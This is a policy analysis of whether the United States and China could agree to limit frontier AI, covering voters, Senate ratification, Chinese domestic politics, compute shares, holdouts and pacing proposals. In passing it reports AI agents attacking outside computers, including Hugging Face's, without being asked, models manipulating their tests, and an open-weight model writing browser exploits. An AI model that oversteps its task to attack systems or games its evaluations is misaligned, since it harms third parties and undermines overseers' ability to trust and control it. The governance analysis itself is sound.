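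Candidates who campaigned against data centres also did well. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for a pause in construction. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars to little effect.

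The results are good evidence that AI companies can lose elections, but weak evidence of support for a treaty. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control as voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. A company can answer most of these complaints by building somewhere else or paying for its own power supply. A voter who wants local control may also dislike a treaty that lets in foreign inspectors.

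The Ohio bans could satisfy local residents and still allow work that a treaty would forbid. A 25-megawatt data centre can power almost 18,000 H100s, which could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over five months.

The towns that voted are not typical of the country, because campaigners usually propose a measure where they expect to win. But opposition extends well beyond them. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

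If enough places in the United States refused data centres, American companies would have to build more slowly while China gave up nothing. This is probably the most realistic way for the United States to end up restraining itself alone, and it wouldn't require a treaty. Companies could limit the effect by building in towns that would accept them or in other countries. The less they could do this, the less reason China would have to offer anything in return for American restraint.

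In November 1982, voters in eight of nine states backed ballot measures calling for a mutual freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year, but the Senate rejected it. President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. He signed a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987, though it is hard to say how much the freeze campaign contributed.

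### From voters to 67 senators

If all 100 US senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. The 17 least populous states have 34 senators and only about 7% of the population. Those senators rarely vote together, but a treaty that most Americans support can still fall far short of 67 votes. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the nuclear test ban treaty, although polls showed large majorities of Americans in favour.

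Voters also pay little attention to treaties. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, cite a poll taken just before the Senate's December 2010 vote on New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia. Most Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. A cap on training operations would be at least as technical and, unlike with a data centre, few people would see its effects from their homes.

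Kreps and colleagues use a formal model to explain what persuades senators. The president knows more than most of them about whether the other country is likely to keep its promises. But a president who dislikes military spending might want arms cuts even if the other country would cheat, so senators have little reason to trust that president's assurances. They look instead to colleagues with defence expertise. A hawkish expert's support is convincing, even if the president won it with concessions on other issues, because a hawk would not endorse a treaty that looked dangerous.

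American presidents who need to win support for an arms control treaty usually agree to more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover. Jimmy Carter came close to winning approval for SALT II this way, before a series of crises changed American views of the Soviet Union. Barack Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, had no trouble with comparable treaties.

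To get an AI treaty ratified, a president might offer more money for military AI or tighter controls on chip sales to China, and either could make Beijing less willing to sign. The model also suggests that a Republican like Trump, who wants to stay ahead of China, could get a treaty ratified with fewer concessions than a Democrat who wanted it more.

Distrust of China would make it politically harder for any president to accept an AI treaty. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. The poll is at least two years old and comes from a partisan source, but few senators would want to defend a treaty that relied on trusting Beijing. Better verification would probably help them defend a treaty more than further proof that voters worry about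 AI would.

AI companies could also lobby against the treaty. They don't always win in Congress. Parts of the industry wanted a ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. However, the companies needed a majority to pass that ban, and they would need only 34 senators to block a treaty.

A president could avoid the two-thirds rule by asking for a simple majority in both houses, as Nixon did in 1972 for a temporary agreement limiting nuclear missiles. A president could make some commitments alone, but the next president could drop them just as easily. Either way, Congress would have to pass a new law to bind companies to a strict cap.

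### Negotiating at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares international negotiation to a game that leaders play at two tables. At one they bargain with foreign governments, and at the other with the people at home whose support they need. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the set of agreements that would win enough support at home. A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

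Suppose American and Chinese negotiators have settled everything except inspections, which they rate from 0 (none) to 10 (unlimited access). The Senate would ratify any level from 5 up, and Chinese leaders would accept any level up to 7, so any level from 5 to 7 would allow a deal. If senators raised their minimum to 6.5, China would have to accept nearly its maximum to get a deal. If they raised it to 8, no deal would be possible.

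A small win-set therefore helps a government in bargaining, unless it is too small to include any deal the other side would accept. During talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. American diplomats could give China the same warning about an AI treaty.

The disadvantage is that China might not believe the United States could keep its side of the bargain. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government makes a sincere promise but can't get it approved at home, as opposed to breaking its word because it gains by cheating. Inspectors can't stop involuntary defection, and the fear of it can prevent a deal even when both leaders want one.

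Putnam argues that leaders who are more independent of domestic pressure should find it easier to reach agreements, but that they bargain from a weaker position. A dictator's diplomats can't credibly say that the public would never allow a concession. This nearly reverses the argument from the polls, since the American public is more worried about AI than the Chinese public, but the American government would find an agreement harder to ratify.

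Xi would still need support from others. Putnam's use of "ratification" includes informal approval by anyone able to block a deal. The Japanese military, for example, had a special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. In China, the people able to block a deal could include senior Party figures, the armed forces and the economic ministries. Large companies and investors also have some influence. In December 2023 a Chinese regulator proposed limits on spending in online games, and the share prices of the biggest game companies plunged. The proposal disappeared from the regulator's website a month later.

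### When Chinese officials respond to the public

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, ran an experiment on Chinese county governments. They posted requests on 2,103 official websites for help in getting a welfare payment, randomly varied the wording, and checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

About a third of the counties answered the basic request. Hinting at collective action or threatening to complain to higher officials raised the response rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. The hint of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing Party member made no clear difference.

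The results suggest that Chinese officials respond more to the risk of trouble than to what people would like, though most counties ignored even the threats, and explaining a welfare payment is very different from deciding on a treaty. People who enjoy using AI would have little reason to protest against a training cap that left their apps working.

China's government faced stronger public pressure just before it ended its zero-COVID policy. For almost three years, it had used lockdowns and mass testing to suppress every outbreak. In late November 2022, a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, a city that had been under lockdown for months. Protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called on Xi to resign. The government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December.

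The protests probably hastened the decision but were not its only cause. The government had already begun to loosen the rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading too fast to contain, and local governments were short of money. Lockdowns disrupted the lives of hundreds of millions of people, whereas a cap on frontier training would directly affect only a few companies and their staff.

The leadership reversed zero-COVID without waiting for public opinion to change. State media had presented the policy as proof that China's political system was strong, and within weeks they were telling people that the virus had become milder. They could change their account of AI just as quickly. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese censors have removed articles calling for access to foreign AI tools or warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work. They could also remove complaints about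 a treaty.

### The domestic cost of backing down

A leader who makes a public threat or promise and then abandons it may lose support at home. Political scientists call this an audience cost, and many of them used to think that democracies were much better at creating it. Jessica Weeks argues that autocrats can face it too, if other senior figures can unite and remove the leader, as Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964. Foreign governments must also be able to see that this could happen.

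Weeks tested the idea on military disputes from 1946 to 1999, reasoning that a country is less likely to resist a threat it believes. The estimated chance of military resistance was about 27% when the threat came from either a democracy or a single-party state, and 48% when it came from a regime in which one person controlled appointments and the security services.

China is a single-party state, but Xi has moved it towards personal rule. He removed the presidential term limit in 2018 and has purged senior generals. His colleagues would therefore find it hard to punish him for accepting a limit on AI, or for abandoning one later.

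Chinese leaders can also choose to make compromise harder for themselves. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that when leaders allow nationalist protests, they show foreign governments that concessions would be risky, because the crowds could turn on them. In 1999 the authorities let protesters attack American diplomatic buildings after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001 they prevented protests after a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American spy plane. Stopping protests signals a willingness to cooperate, according to ChinaFile's description of Weiss's later book, *Powerful Patriots*. For that book, Weiss studied dozens of protests between 1985 and 2012 and conducted more than 170 interviews (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2014).

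If Beijing allowed public anger to build against an "unequal" AI treaty, its refusal to sign would become more credible. Public enthusiasm for chatbots does not have this effect. *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020) argues more generally that leaders of any state can increase or reduce the domestic pressure on themselves, but the pressure usually starts higher in democracies.

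Chinese people seem to care whether their government keeps its word. In survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found substantial disapproval of empty threats and broken commitments, which stemmed mainly from concern about China's international reputation. Xi might therefore lose some support at home if he openly broke an AI treaty. A secret violation would not reduce his support unless the public heard about it.

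### How Beijing could present a limit

These findings suggest that the enthusiasm for AI seen in the polls puts little pressure on Beijing in either direction, so China's leaders could accept a limit if they thought it useful and then explain it to the public.

China's government has restricted popular technology before. In August 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online gaming in a normal week. Many parents approved, and the children had no way to fight the rule. Adults who use AI at work would be a more powerful group, but they could keep the models they already had.

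Weiss and Allan Dafoe studied how Chinese people react to their government's restraint in territorial disputes. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports that people disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague threats that came to nothing. They also rated the government more highly when it linked restraint now to success later, according to a summary by PoliSciData. Territory arouses much stronger feelings than AI training runs, so Beijing should find a limit on AI easier to explain, as long as it doesn't look like a surrender to Washington.

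Beijing could present a limit on AI as a safety measure. Xi already says that AI must stay under human control, and some Chinese scientists go much further. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. *Superintelligence development*, a commentary in Macau Post Daily, uses Beijing's diplomatic language to argue for going slowly, and says that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. The newspaper doesn't speak for the leadership, but the commentary shows that official language can be used to argue for a limit.

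Foreign pressure could strengthen the Chinese officials and scientists who already want more caution. Putnam describes this happening at a 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany and Japan promised policies to speed up growth and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. Each government contained a minority that already wanted what the other governments were asking for, and the agreement helped that minority win. It is unclear how much influence the equivalent group has in Beijing.

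Beijing could also present a treaty as recognition that China is an equal of the United States. The terms would then have to look equal, such as the same cap and inspections for both countries. Many American senators would prefer terms that preserve the American lead, so the terms easiest for Xi to defend could be the hardest to ratify in Washington.

On this reading, the main obstacle remains, because China's leaders have their own reasons for wanting rapid AI development. A Chinese promise also looks less durable, because few people would object if the government dropped a limit the public had never asked for. American voters could at least complain if a president abandoned a popular treaty, though this has not stopped presidents from leaving other treaties.

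### What could change opinion

Job losses could make AI a much more important issue for voters in both countries. But someone who has lost a job to AI will probably want income, retraining or a ban on replacing workers, and a cap on training the next model would provide none of these. Governments would therefore be more likely to slow the use of AI than its development. China's cabinet has already urged local governments to show this kind of caution.

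Unemployment would worry Beijing more if it led to protests. Even then, the leadership might press on, as it did in the 1990s, when it kept restructuring state companies despite layoffs and protests by some workers. If people learned from those layoffs to fear being left behind, as Asterisk suggests, many might respond to a new wave by learning AI faster instead of turning against it.

A serious accident would give both governments a more direct reason to limit frontier models. After an earlier disaster, China slowed a technology that was a symbol of national success. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people, and workers buried part of the wreckage, which caused outrage online. The next month the government reduced train speeds and suspended approval of new high-speed lines.

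An AI accident might be easier to hide than a train crash. Its effect would depend on whom people blamed. If an American model caused a disaster in China, Beijing could demand limits without admitting fault. But if each country accused the other of an attack, both publics would probably want their own side to develop AI faster.

The change might also be brief. China resumed building high-speed lines on a large scale within about a year of the Wenzhou crash. Arms treaties often take longer than that to negotiate, so supporters of an AI limit would need to have much of the text ready before an accident.

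## Whether fewer than all states would be enough

Governments could finish an AI treaty sooner after an accident if it needed only a few signatures. The number it needs depends on what it forbids. A cap on very large training runs would need only a few states to sign, but a rule on misuse would need nearly all of them.

### Where the computing power is

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI (2026). In the first half of 2026, the American share of new computing power was 78% (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

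In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the American lead over China in AI computing power at nine to one. Epoch AI's shares imply seven or eight to one. The difference between the two estimates may come from chips that American companies own abroad. Epoch AI found that five of those companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so American law could reach some chips in other countries.

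Chipmaking is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Two South Korean companies and one American one dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, and chip factories everywhere depend on the Dutch company ASML. The United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could therefore cover more than 80% of existing AI computing power and nearly all of the new supply. (Taiwan's place in a treaty would be awkward, because China claims the island and objects when it joins international agreements as a state.)

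The computing capacity outside the United States and China is still large in absolute terms. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so biggest AI data centres, three of them in China, have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world total. That puts the world total at about 44 million H100s and the 18% outside the two countries at about 8 million, which is 80 times the size of the cluster that could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Many owners in many countries share those chips, but a government that refused to sign could take over the ones on its territory.

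### What a holdout could do, and how quickly

A holdout, meaning a state that stays out of an agreement or leaves it, can undo a rule fastest by publishing a model's weights, because copies can spread around the world within hours. In a test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by examining fixes that had not yet reached users. If one capable state keeps publishing models like this, no agreement among the others can keep such models from criminals.

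Companies and researchers could move within months. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that a one-year delay would cost an American AI data centre more than doubling its electricity price would. If a treaty delayed a company's project, the company could therefore gain by moving, even to a country with expensive power. Chips cost about the same everywhere, so refusing to supply them would probably deter a move better than making the new location more expensive.

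MIRI accepts that a few researchers could greatly help a holdout's programme. Its proposed agreement would forbid member states' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere in the world, and would pay for former AI developers to move into safer work. The payments seem more practical than the ban, because a holdout could refuse to hand over a researcher, and an American ban on teaching or publishing would probably face a free-speech challenge.

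Continued research would take a holdout longest. Suppose a holdout has one hundredth of the computing power that a forbidden model needs today. If better methods cut the requirement sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the holdout could build the model in about 2.6 years. If the requirement only halves each year, it would need about 6.6 years. The second figure is more realistic if most of the world's laboratories have stopped looking for better methods, and it fits MIRI's view that a holdout short of chips would need many years. Even at the slower rate, an agreement that some states refuse to join would work only for a limited time unless its members keep chips from those states or persuade them to join.

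A partial agreement could still lower the risk of a global catastrophe, although people who worry about holdouts often point out that one reckless project could cause one. If ten projects each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If eight stop, it falls to 2%. But MIRI warns that the most cautious developers would be the ones to stop. If the remaining two hurried to exploit their opportunity and each became five times as dangerous, the total would rise to 9.8%, and the agreement would not have reduced the risk. Whether a partial agreement helps therefore depends on who stays out and whether the members can slow them down.

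### How universal earlier treaties became

| Treaty | Members | Notable absentees | Known violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 190 | India, Israel and Pakistan; North Korea announced its withdrawal | Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | Syria; Russia, according to Western governments |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 | Egypt, Israel | Soviet Union |
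| Montreal Protocol | 198, including every UN member | None | Illegal producers in China; Russia missed a deadline |

Few states are outside the nuclear treaty, but they include most of those that built a bomb after it was too late to join as a recognised nuclear power. Four of the world's nine nuclear-armed states are now outside it. Still, nine is fewer than the 15 to 25 countries that President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The treaty is not the only reason, because American security guarantees also discouraged some countries from building them.

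Treaty membership is weak evidence of compliance, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and international investigators later blamed its government for several further chemical attacks.

These treaties survived states that stayed out or cheated partly because the damage was limited. Illegal CFC-11 slightly delayed the recovery of the ozone layer. North Korea's bombs made the world more dangerous but didn't give it control over other countries' bombs. Information sharing and safety testing for AI could likewise work despite holdouts, but a ban on superintelligence could not if a single successful attempt to build it would be as decisive as the ban's supporters fear.

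### Designs that need fewer participants

Several recent proposals try to slow AI, or make it safer, without waiting for every state.

| Design | Who has to comply | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in one company | That company | Less careful rivals |
| Limits agreed among democracies | Frontier companies in those countries | Competition law, or China catching up |
| An American waiting period | American frontier companies | Congress, or a delay longer than the American lead |
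| American pacing behind a lead in chips | American companies and allied chip suppliers | Theft, smuggling or a pooled Chinese project |
| Agreed warning signs | The United States and China | A dispute over whether a sign has appeared |
| Incident alerts | The United States and China | A government that stays silent |
| Keeping dangerous AI from criminals | Every state whose developers could publish it | One release |

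Much of the current interest began with "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter by employees of leading AI companies. They warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and urged the US government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that by September more than 1,300 people had signed the letter and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories didn't specify a mechanism, which made the letter easier to sign but left it unclear who would have to follow which rules.

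Another letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), called on frontier laboratories to negotiate a common pacing framework themselves and let third parties check it. This would not require a treaty, and perhaps fewer than ten companies would have to agree. But competitors that agree to hold back a product may break competition law, and a laboratory that refused to join would gain customers.

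### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and in the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research.

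The September plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
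3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has begun working with such evaluators. This is useful practice for inspection, but the evaluators can't inspect a company that doesn't invite them. The second step would cover the current leaders and leave out China. The third includes China, but Amodei also wants to keep export controls, and Wang Yi's definition of fairness rules out pursuing one-sided advantage. Anthropic argued in May that a secure American lead would make safety talks with China more likely to succeed. That could be right if Beijing concludes that it can't win the race, but if Washington promises never to give up its lead, Beijing also has less to gain from a deal.

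In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed American legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to independent testing and admit evaluators. Companies would also have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

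All this requires only a few American companies to comply, but the delay would be short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60–90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up.

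Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. This seems to be his main disagreement with Amodei. The United States can act alone if a few extra months are enough, but China has to take part if safety takes a decade.

The November plan also faces opposition in the United States. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain, for example by imposing costs that only large companies can afford.

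Sacks has a point about motives, since Anthropic could afford evaluators and audits more easily than a start-up. But the waiting period would fall mainly on companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass tougher laws and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. A company trying to use federal regulation to protect itself would usually ask for it to block tougher state laws and limit the company's liability.

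The US may be able to restrain AI companies without Congress. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration has already applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It did so under a secret system that amounts to licensing. Other governments would find it hard to rely on this restraint because they can't read the system's rules.

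### A coalition of democracies

According to The Decoder's summary, Amodei's earlier essay on AI policy, from June 2026, proposed that democracies share chip supply chains and deny them to adversaries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to such a coalition. He also argues that inspectors need access where the risks are, not just where governments already trust one another, and that countries are unlikely to obey rules they didn't help write. He wants a UN process on verification and a larger role for the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks.

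Ryan is right about access, since a coalition without China couldn't inspect Chinese laboratories. But wide participation doesn't guarantee inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 members and still has no inspectors. Ryan recalls that negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for it, until the United States rejected the text in 2001.

A training cap should probably begin with the states that have the chips and admit others later. Developing countries matter more to a rule on misuse, because their hospitals and power grids are often poorly defended and criminals could work from any of them.

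### Can the United States afford to slow down alone?

Parrack argues that fewer than all states would be enough, provided that pacing means limiting the computing power companies devote to research while they continue to sell and use AI. The argument relies on America's large lead in computing power rather than its lead in research, which is only a few months.

A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because adding more experiments and AI researchers brings diminishing returns. The American laboratory could match its rival's speed with about 29% of its own computing power (1 divided by 3.5). With 57%, which is twice what its rival has, it would still do research about 1.4 times as fast.

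The United States would also have far more AI at work in its economy and armed forces. Suppose it has nine units of computing power and China has one. If each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, which gives Parrack's ratio of 17 to 1.

Parrack adds that pacing might not slow progress at all. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organisations of misconduct by its agents. Working more slowly might have prevented some of this. It would also give American companies time to protect their models, which China could otherwise copy, closing much of the gap overnight.

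One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power while the United States couldn't. This could undermine Parrack's comparison of single laboratories. If half of America's nine units belonged to four equal frontier laboratories, each would have 1.1 units, barely more than a combined Chinese project. The US government would then have to let its companies work together, or accept that China could match any one of them.

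Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States slowed down. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or 3% of the world's stock. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. This smuggling is serious, but the United States could keep a large lead even if it grew. If smuggled chips make up 30% of China's total and their number tripled, the American lead would fall from nine to one to a little more than five to one.

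The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. If it led by six months and its industry progressed at half China's speed, China would catch up in a year. Officials might notice late, because companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Parrack's version of pacing is safer because it can keep American research at least as fast as China's.

The same feature limits how much American pacing can improve safety. If the United States won't go slower than China, China's fastest pace becomes the minimum for both. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, partly answers this by arguing that slowing American models would probably slow open-weight models elsewhere too. Developers abroad can train their models on the answers of American ones, a shortcut called distillation, and would have less to copy if American models advanced more slowly.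 How much this would slow China is uncertain. MIRI expects that if the leader stopped alone, the country in second place would catch up and carry on.

Some people think no slowdown is possible. Bessent said in September that "We can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which Washington fears that China will catch up and Beijing fears falling further behind. This fairly describes both governments' public positions, but it doesn't rule out Parrack's kind of pacing, which would leave the United States ahead. It is a stronger objection to the multi-year slowdown Lifland wants.

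### Agreeing when to brake

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries stop trying to agree on how fast AI should develop. They would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development to slow or pause when the signs appear. Possible signs include:

- a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
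- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

This would require less of both governments at the start, since neither would have to slow down until a sign appeared. It would also give them a shared definition of the problem before an emergency. But most signs would appear inside laboratories, where only the home government and perhaps a few evaluators could see them. A company could also avoid a test it expected its model to fail.

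Which countries the brake applies to matters as much as which signs trigger it. The United States is ahead, so its models would probably show most of the signs first. If only the country whose models showed the signs had to slow down, China could catch up while American companies waited. If both had to slow down, Beijing would have to restrain Chinese companies because of evidence from an American laboratory, and might suspect a trick. A mutual brake is still the better choice, but China would need to examine the evidence itself.

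Wagman used to work on preventing money laundering, a field that offers a way to extend such a pact to other countries. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force has about 40 members, including China and the United States, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because foreign banks become wary of customers in any country on its lists. Cloud companies and chip sellers could become similarly wary of customers in a country that ignored the warning signs, though this would have little effect on China or the United States.

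### Deals on incidents and criminals

Narrower deals would not require countries to slow AI development. Zhang and Du argue that the United States and China share an interest in containing cyber incidents before they spread through common software and third countries. The Center for American Progress recommended an "AI red phone", a joint definition of a genuine security threat, regular meetings and the open publication of research on controlling AI. The two governments have since agreed to create the red phone, in the form of their incident channel.

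The proposed definition of a security threat could matter more than the channel for talks. In late August, a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV said that talks should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States should prove that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets much of the second condition, because US restrictions have fallen harder on American models than on Chinese open-weight ones.

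A channel works with two participants, but they might never hear about an outage caused by an AI system in a third country. Other states could easily join later.

Keeping powerful AI from terrorists and criminals, Bessent's preferred subject, would need far wider compliance, though it sounds equally modest. Developers in China, the United States and any other country that learned to train comparable models would have to stop publishing their most capable weights, and China has made open models central to its AI strategy. The attacks on Firefox used weights that anyone could already download, so even full compliance from now on would leave that ability available.
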